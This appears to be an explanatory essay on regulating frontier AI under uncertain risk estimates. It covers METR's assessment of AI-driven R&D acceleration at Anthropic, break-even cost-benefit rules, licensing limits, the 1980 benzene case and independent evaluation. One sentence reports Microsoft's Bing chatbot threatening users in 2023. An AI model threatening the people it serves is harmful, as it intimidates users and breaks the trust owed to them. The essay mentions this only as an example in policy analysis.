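METR's own investigation ran from August to late October and was published on 5 November. Its public evidence comes mainly from benchmark results, combined in an internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. In the main analysis, Anthropic's scores rose 1.9 times as fast (interval 1.5 to 2.8) after October 2025 as they had between March 2024 and October 2025.

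The interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. Other assumptions about how task difficulty is distributed gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and METR thought most of them fitted the data about equally well. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that the figure falls to 1.4 when the analysis includes models from other companies. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, attributes a rise from about 1.7 to 1.9 to adding recent internal Anthropic models.

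METR's measure also differs from the one in Anthropic's policy. The policy refers to the fastest sustained rate of past progress, whereas METR's baseline included a fairly slow stretch for Anthropic, which could exaggerate the speed-up. The policy also covers overall capabilities, while the index covers tasks with clear answers. After weighing all this against other evidence, most of the METR team settled on "about twice as fast".

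They also had to judge how much of the speed-up came from AI. METR confidently ruled out faster growth in training compute and put AI's share in October at roughly 80%, which it called a subjective estimate. Anthropic's staff had no consensus, and one named hiring as probably the biggest factor. If the pace of progress has doubled and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, AI alone has raised the pace 1.8-fold. Someone could argue from this that the company was still below the threshold, but the policy requires only that AI is plausibly the cause.

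In informal polls on Slack, Anthropic's staff said that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR treated this as very loose evidence. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, argues that it is compatible with a mere doubling of overall progress. Progress comes from more computing power as well as better methods. If each used to supply half of it, and computing power keeps growing at its old rate, methods have to improve three times as fast to double the total:

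0.5 + 0.5 × 3 = 2

Finding better methods takes experiments as well as researchers' labour. In a simple economic model where the two matter equally, tripling the pace through labour alone requires nine times (3²) as much labour. Cotra raises this to perhaps ten because the easiest ideas run out first. But if labour were weighted at 70% instead of 50%, 4.8 times as much would be enough. The match with the poll therefore only weakly supports either figure.

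### The decision and the evidence outsiders saw

In early November, Anthropic stated in the prospectus for its public share sale that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. According to *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), on 9 November Anthropic wrote in the document accompanying Claude Mythos 5.2 that this model did not meet the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". The next day, Anthropic amended the prospectus to say that it had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models rather than on what it had observed in current ones.

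Zinner considers the two statements compatible, since one is about a single model and the other about where the company's research is heading. But the second depends on a forecast, and Anthropic's statement gives neither a probability nor a date. A company that sees a 40% chance of doubled progress next year might say it doesn't expect it, while a more cautious one might act on the same estimate. Each developer decides how likely something must be before it "expects" it. A forecast does have an advantage over waiting for proof, because a warning based only on observed progress might come too late.

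Outsiders could check little of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic said the redacted information was confidential and could help other developers go faster. Readers saw the benchmark analysis and METR's main conclusions, but not its reasons for attributing most of the continuing speed-up to AI or its analysis of possible bottlenecks.

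METR itself saw much more, including scores for unreleased models, internal training data and interviews with about 15 employees. But Anthropic could refuse individual requests, and METR neither asked for nor received access to the unreleased models. METR acknowledged that the redactions left readers relying on its judgement "much more than would be ideal". It also said that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, so another evaluator with the same access might have reached a different number.

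## Which regulatory decisions a subjective estimate can support

A regulator usually needs to know only whether a risk is large enough to justify a particular measure, not exactly how large it is. If the measure is cheap, people whose estimates of the risk differ tenfold may still agree on whether it is justified.

### The break-even rule

A measure is worth taking if the harm it should prevent, on average, exceeds its cost. The lowest probability that justifies acting is therefore

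break-even probability = cost of acting / harm avoided

Here the harm avoided is what the measure would save, on average, if the disaster were otherwise certain.

Consider a safeguard that halves the chance of a $1 trillion loss. It avoids $500 billion of harm, so at a cost of $1 billion its break-even probability is 0.2%. Imagine that two panels put the chance of the loss at 0.38% and 3%, the medians that superforecasters and AI experts gave for extinction through AI in the 2022 tournament. Whether their disagreement matters depends on the price of the safeguard:

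| Cost of the safeguard | Break-even probability | Panel that says 0.38% | Panel that says 3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | 0.2% | Act | Act |
| $5 billion | 1% | Don't act | Act |
| $20 billion | 4% | Don't act | Don't act |

The panels give different advice only if the safeguard costs between $1.9 billion and $15 billion. Outside that range, the regulator can decide without knowing which panel is right.

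The regulator can use the same arithmetic to value further research. If the regulator thinks the two panels equally likely to be right, the average estimate is 1.69% and the $5 billion safeguard is worth buying. But if 0.38% is the right figure, the regulator pays $5 billion to avoid $1.9 billion of expected harm. Research that revealed which panel was right would prevent that $3.1 billion mistake half the time, so it would be worth up to $1.55 billion. A study that identifies the right panel four times out of five is worth about $240 million. One that does so seven times out of ten is worth nothing, because the regulator would buy the safeguard whatever the study found. For the $1 billion safeguard, even perfect research is worth nothing by this measure, and waiting for it would leave the risk in place.

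The decision also depends on how much of the loss the safeguard would prevent. If it prevented a tenth instead of half, the break-even probability at $1 billion would rise from 0.2% to 1%. A reader commenting in AI as Normal Technology, the newsletter that published Narayanan and Kapoor's essay, pointed out that a probability of doom does not show what a policy would change.

The cost and the probability must also cover the same period. A 3% chance spread evenly over 75 years is about 0.04% a year, so if the safeguard cost $1 billion every year, neither panel's estimate would justify it.

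People often quote probabilities of catastrophe without comparing them with any cost. *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* gives the example of Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, who called herself a techno-optimist because she put the chance of doom at only 15%. A 15% chance of the $1 trillion loss would justify spending up to $75 billion on the safeguard. Narayanan and Kapoor complain that experts turn vague fears into precise numbers, which policymakers then turn back into vague fears. Policymakers who apply the break-even rule at least have to use the number, though the rule does not make it more reliable.

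### Matching the estimate to the decision

Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, argue that the more heavily a decision relies on a risk threshold, the more reliable the estimates behind it should be. Five common uses demand very different levels of reliability:

| Use | What the estimate has to get right | Cost of a mistake | Can current estimates support it? |
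|---|---|---|---|
| Ranking safeguards | Which one prevents more harm for the money | Some money goes to the second-best safeguard | Often |
| Directing inspections | Which systems are likelier to have problems | Wasted visits and missed faults | Often, with some random checks |
| Triggering a review | Whether the risk might exceed a low level | A short delay, or a missed warning | Yes, if the trigger is low |
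| Setting a licensing limit | Whether the total risk is below a fixed level | A dangerous release, or a safe product kept off the market | Only alongside other evidence |
| Imposing a broad ban | Whether the risk outweighs everything the ban gives up | Large lost benefits, or a catastrophe | Rarely on their own |

A ranking of safeguards can be correct even when the estimates of total risk are far off, as the discussion of risk models showed. But leaving out a scenario that only one of the safeguards would prevent can change the order.

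Inspections have the advantage of testing the risk estimates used to target them. An agency that can inspect ten of 50 AI systems might choose the eight that experts consider riskiest and two at random. If inspectors keep finding equally serious faults in the randomly chosen systems, the agency will know within a year or two that the experts' ranking is not working.

A review is cheap enough that even a very low probability of a large loss can justify it. If a review costs $5 million and has a one-in-ten chance of preventing the $1 trillion loss, it breaks even when the probability of that loss is 1 in 20,000. Koessler and colleagues suggest that when an estimate crosses a threshold, the company might have to tell its board or the regulator, either of which could have the power to veto a release, or run deeper tests with outside evaluators. They want risk thresholds to inform such decisions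 but not determine them, at least until the estimates improve.

### Why a limit needs an upper bound

A licensing limit raises a harder problem because the scenarios nobody modelled count towards the total risk. If the limit is 1% and the modelled scenarios add up to 0.4%, the missing ones might add 0.1% or 2%, so the regulator cannot tell whether the system passes. The regulator needs an upper bound, which the true risk is unlikely to exceed, to grant a licence, but a lower bound is enough to refuse one. If the modelled scenarios alone come to at least 1.5%, adding the others cannot bring the total under the limit.

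Jackson and colleagues also think that enforcing a threshold may require cautious assumptions and upper-bound estimates, while choosing between safeguards may need only a lower bound or an idea of which way the risk would move. They therefore expect regulators to use different models for different questions.

Judging a system by the upper bound of its estimated risk makes a limit harder to meet. If the upper end of an honest range is ten times the best estimate, a system needs a best estimate of at most 0.1% to pass a limit of 1%. A regulator who has already set the limit low to be safe would be counting the same caution twice.

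Other industries use such limits, but with much better data. Under American aviation rules, a failure that would prevent an aircraft from flying and landing safely should have a probability of no more than 1 in a billion per flight hour. Britain's nuclear regulator considers a yearly risk of death to a member of the public unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 and broadly acceptable below 1 in a million. Between those limits, the operator has to keep reducing the risk until the cost of doing more would be "grossly disproportionate" to the benefit.

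Errors in an estimate matter less under the British arrangement than under a single limit. An estimate in the middle of the band could be almost ten times too high or too low without changing which rule applies, and within the band the decision depends mostly on comparing safeguards. Critics find the test vague and say it can hold back innovation. Even this band may be too narrow for AI catastrophe, because the final estimates of the sceptics and the concerned group of 2023 were about 170-fold apart, while the two British limits are 100-fold apart.

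A risk limit fixed in advance also stops a company from estimating a 2% risk and then deciding that 2% is acceptable. But Koessler and colleagues acknowledge that it gives the company a reason to produce a lower estimate. Like Anterola and colleagues, they would use risk estimates mainly to help set capability thresholds.

A broad ban needs the strongest case because it gives up the benefits of whatever it forbids. If a ban would certainly prevent the $1 trillion loss but cost $100 billion in lost benefits, it would break even when the probability of the loss was 10%, far above both panels' estimates. A ban on one dangerous use might give up very little, so a much lower probability could justify it. A temporary ban usually gives up less than a permanent one, although it may also prevent less harm if other countries continue the banned activity.

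### What a government owes the people it restricts

The break-even rule adds up costs and benefits without accounting for who bears them or whether those people have a right to an explanation. Narayanan and Kapoor think these considerations matter as much as the arithmetic. They argue that the state in a liberal democracy should not limit people's freedom because of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. A government that acts on a probability must therefore be able to explain it to the public. That explanation has to come from the forecaster, and they think no forecaster has an adequate one for the probability of human extinction from AI.

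The need for an explanation grows when a policy is burdensome and the burden falls unevenly. Narayanan and Kapoor give the example of restricting the release of open AI models, which anyone can download and modify. The people and companies that would benefit from those models would have to give them up because of a speculative future danger.

Narayanan and Kapoor also put the burden of proof on those who want restrictions, who must justify their estimates and answer the suspicion that they are too high. Narayanan and Kapoor see no matching duty to examine why forecasters might underestimate the risk, because nobody is using low estimates to restrict anyone's freedom. If that changed, they would want low estimates examined just as closely. They do not object to companies using risk forecasts privately, and they accept forecasts of AI milestones for lower-stakes policies, such as preparing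 for economic disruption.

They conclude that governments should choose policies that suit a range of risk estimates and help even if the risk is negligible. Their later essay *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, favours reducing uncertainty and building resilience, meaning society's ability to withstand and recover from harm. Their more recent essay *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, also published by the institute, adds that keeping dangerous capabilities out of wide circulation can gain a few months at most.

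This last claim is about what restrictions achieve, so it affects the break-even calculation however likely the loss is. If the $1 trillion loss were equally likely to occur at any time over ten years, a three-month delay would avoid only a fortieth of it, or $25 billion. A restriction costing $1 billion would then break even at a 4% probability of the loss instead of 0.2%. But if defenders used the three months to halve the danger, the break-even probability would return to about 0.2%.

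### Doing nothing also rests on an estimate

Several readers of AI as Normal Technology replied that uncertainty weakens the case against restricting AI as well as the case for it. Narayanan and Kapoor say that nobody can estimate the risk, but also that restricting AI development is unnecessary and likely to increase the risk. One reader asked how they could know this, and suggested that policies should also help if the risk turns out to be high. Another agreed with Tetlock and colleagues that governments cannot avoid judging likelihoods. A third complained that the debate neglects the possibly enormous losses from restricting AI, which are also uncertain.

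A reader who put the risk at about 1 in 10,000 offered a thought experiment in which governments learn from a reliable source that aliens will arrive in 20 years, but learn nothing else about them. Governments would have no past cases or theory for estimating the danger, but hardly anyone would conclude that they should ignore the aliens. The reader thought spending 0.5% of American GDP to influence the aliens' values would be justified if there were a reasonable way to do it.

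These replies show that inaction also needs reasons, but not that those reasons must be as strong as the reasons for regulating, because by long tradition a government needs a stronger justification for restricting people than for leaving them alone. That tradition offers less support to a developer whose product endangers others, since those people have not agreed to bear the risk.

*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) objects to demanding too much evidence before acting. Developers hold much of the evidence and choose what to disclose. After Microsoft's Bing chatbot threatened users in 2023, the company never published a report on what went wrong. Some harms are also harder to measure than others, so a government that waits for good evidence will tend to neglect them. If regulators can act only on evidence that only companies can provide, companies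 gain by not collecting or sharing it.

Casper and colleagues compare today's calls for evidence with earlier efforts to delay rules on tobacco and fossil fuels. In 1965 a cancer doctor told Congress to take no action on smoking without "reasonably positive evidence". The comparison shows how an industry can exploit scientific doubt, but it isn't evidence that AI is as dangerous as tobacco.

They propose that governments start modestly, with rules that help people find and study the risks. Such rules cost little, so they pass the break-even test even when the probability of harm is low, and they produce the evidence that Narayanan and Kapoor say is missing. The two sides could therefore agree on compulsory disclosure even if they still disagree about limits and bans.

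### Tiny probabilities of vast harm

The break-even rule gives strange results when the possible harm is vast. At $10 million a life, the deaths of 8 billion people would be a loss of $80 quadrillion. A $1 billion measure that halved the chance of extinction would then break even if that chance were 1 in 40 million. Counting future generations would lower the break-even probability much further. For someone who considers extinction infinitely bad, any probability above zero would justify the measure.

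Narayanan and Kapoor compare this to Pascal's wager, the argument that even a minute chance of eternal punishment makes it rational to believe in God. Philosophers also discuss "Pascal's mugging", in which an unarmed mugger talks Pascal into handing over his wallet by promising an astronomically large reward. The promise is almost certainly false, but the mugger can always offer a reward large enough to outweigh its improbability.

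One reader of *AI as Normal Technology* replied that acting on a small probability is often sensible, since nobody would want a critical part of a nuclear power plant to have a 1 in 10,000 chance of breaking. The reader added that the people most worried about AI usually consider catastrophe fairly likely, so their case does not depend on tiny probabilities. Even the sceptics' 2023 estimate of 0.12% was far above 1 in 40 million.

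The estimate for the reactor part rests on better evidence than the mugger's promise does. Engineers can test the part and know that a stronger one will reduce the risk. When someone claims that a policy would reduce the chance of extinction by 1 in 40 million, nobody can tell whether the policy might instead increase the chance by the same amount. If both are equally likely, the policy has no expected benefit. A government that accepted a thousand such claims at $1 billion each would also spend $1 trillion.

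A regulator can avoid most of this trouble by asking for evidence that a measure would reduce the risk and checking whether it is worth its cost without counting extinction. The $1 billion safeguard passes the second test if the chance of the $1 trillion loss is more than 0.2%. A measure that is worthwhile only if a vast, untestable harm is counted needs an open political decision, not just a cost-benefit calculation.

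### The benzene case

American courts have considered how much evidence of risk a regulator needs. In the late 1970s the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) tried to cut the legal limit for benzene in workplace air from 10 parts per million to 1. Benzene causes leukaemia, and OSHA's policy was to reduce exposure to any carcinogen as far as feasible unless someone proved a certain level was safe. The U.S. Supreme Court rejected the new limit in 1980.

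Justice John Paul Stevens, writing for a plurality of the judges, held that OSHA first had to show it was "at least more likely than not" that the old limit left workers facing a significant risk. OSHA did not have to show that any worker would probably fall ill. Stevens wrote that a one-in-a-billion chance of dying of cancer from a drink of chlorinated water clearly could not be significant, but that a reasonable person might well see a significant risk in a one-in-a-thousand chance of death from regularly breathing petrol vapour.

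Stevens added that the requirement was "not a mathematical straitjacket". OSHA did not have to calculate an exact probability or reach scientific certainty. It could make cautious assumptions that might overprotect workers, as long as reputable scientists supported them.

The evidence in the case may have been strong enough. An industry witness testified that benzene at existing levels would kill at most two of about 30,000 workers every six years. At that rate, a worker's risk over a 45-year career would be 1 in 2,000, half the risk that Stevens thought a reasonable person might act on. OSHA lost because it relied on its general policy instead of making a finding about the size of the risk.

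Justice Lewis Powell, who agreed with the result, thought that expert testimony and opinion could be enough if no known method produced a reasonable number. He also thought the law ruled out costs wholly disproportionate to the benefits. Justice Thurgood Marshall dissented. According to the Environmental Law Reporter's *Industrial Union Dept. AFL-CIO v. American Petroleum Inst*, he thought the law did not require OSHA to find a significant risk or to balance costs and benefits. The following year, the Supreme Court upheld cotton dust limits that OSHA had set without comparing costs and benefits.

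These decisions interpret one law on workplace safety, and Congress could write a different test for AI. If an AI law used similar wording, a regulator might be able to rely on an expert panel if it explained why no better method existed and what the panel's judgement was based on. Much would depend on the threshold for significant risk. If the threshold were 0.1%, estimates of 0.38% and 3% would both support a finding of significant risk. If it were 1%, a regulator who found the two estimates equally credible could not show that the risk was more likely than not above the threshold.

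### What precaution would ask instead

A precautionary law would make the developer show that its system was safe enough. Stevens noted that Congress had sometimes done this for toxic substances. With a line at 1% and the same two estimates, the evidence is so evenly balanced that whoever has to prove the case loses. The developer would lose too, because it could not show that the risk was more likely than not below the line.

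A law that required developers to prove catastrophe was impossible would amount to a ban on advanced AI systems, because none could pass. The Supreme Court plurality in the 1980 benzene case saw a similar problem with OSHA's policy, since thousands of workplace substances were known or suspected carcinogens. A more workable law could require developers to test for specified dangers, show that their safeguards resist attack, and justify an upper bound on the remaining risk.

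Stevens also suggested that OSHA could set a benzene limit of 5 parts per million and still require monitoring and medical tests below it. The results would show whether the limit was too high, and workers who were unusually sensitive could leave the area before suffering permanent harm. An AI regulator could likewise approve a model on condition that the developer watches for misuse and reports it. This works best if the developer can withdraw the model, which is impossible once people have downloaded copies.

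### Who makes the estimate and who can challenge it

An estimate will be of little use if an interested party controls it, whoever holds the burden of proof. Some participants in the workshop described by Jackson and colleagues wanted developers, who know the most about their systems, to build the basic risk models and let outsiders check and extend them. The participants also wanted to stop any organisation from working for a developer and later auditing it. One remedy would be to assign evaluators at random from an approved pool. A regulator could pay them from a fee charged to all developers, so that no evaluator depended on pleasing a particular company.

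Koessler and colleagues suggest giving each step of a risk model to different assessors. For a biological attack, one group might estimate how much AI helps someone acquire a pathogen, and another how much it helps them release it. This makes it harder for anyone to adjust their answer to reach a total they want. The organisers still have to tell each group what to assume about the earlier steps, or the combined result will be wrong.

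Researchers and advisers have interests too. Casper and colleagues found that a well-known article calling for evidence-based AI policy did not disclose that five of its 17 authors had ties to for-profit companies. The article later included a note that several authors had unlisted affiliations, but the note did not name those affiliations. A regulator should ask every panel member about employment, shareholdings and funding, including funding from groups that campaign for tighter rules.

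Publishing a risk model's assumptions lets others find its mistakes, but some details could help an attacker. Workshop participants therefore favoured releasing information in tiers, so that the main conclusions could be shared widely but only trusted technical bodies would see the detailed scenarios, the numbers and parts of the model's structure. They also wanted legal protection for companies that report a danger in good faith before fixing it, since companies may otherwise not report it.

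A right to contest the estimate would partly answer Narayanan and Kapoor's objection. Developers should be able to argue that the estimate is too high, and people exposed to the risk that it is too low. If the evidence is secret, an independent reviewer with full access to it could hear the challenge. The regulator should then publish the reasons for its decision, including why it rejected any serious challenge.

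Estimates also need replacing when their assumptions fail. Jackson and colleagues recommend recording each assumption with its evidence and the experts' confidence in it. If a model assumes 1,000 attempted attacks a year and monitoring finds 3,000, its estimate of expected harm is a third of what it should be, even if everything else is right. A much more capable AI model, a new kind of attack or a surprising test result should also prompt a new estimate before the next yearly review. The new estimate should come before any change to the rule, because experts may judge the danger differently after such an event, as the second biosecurity panel did after AI matched expert virologists on a troubleshooting test.
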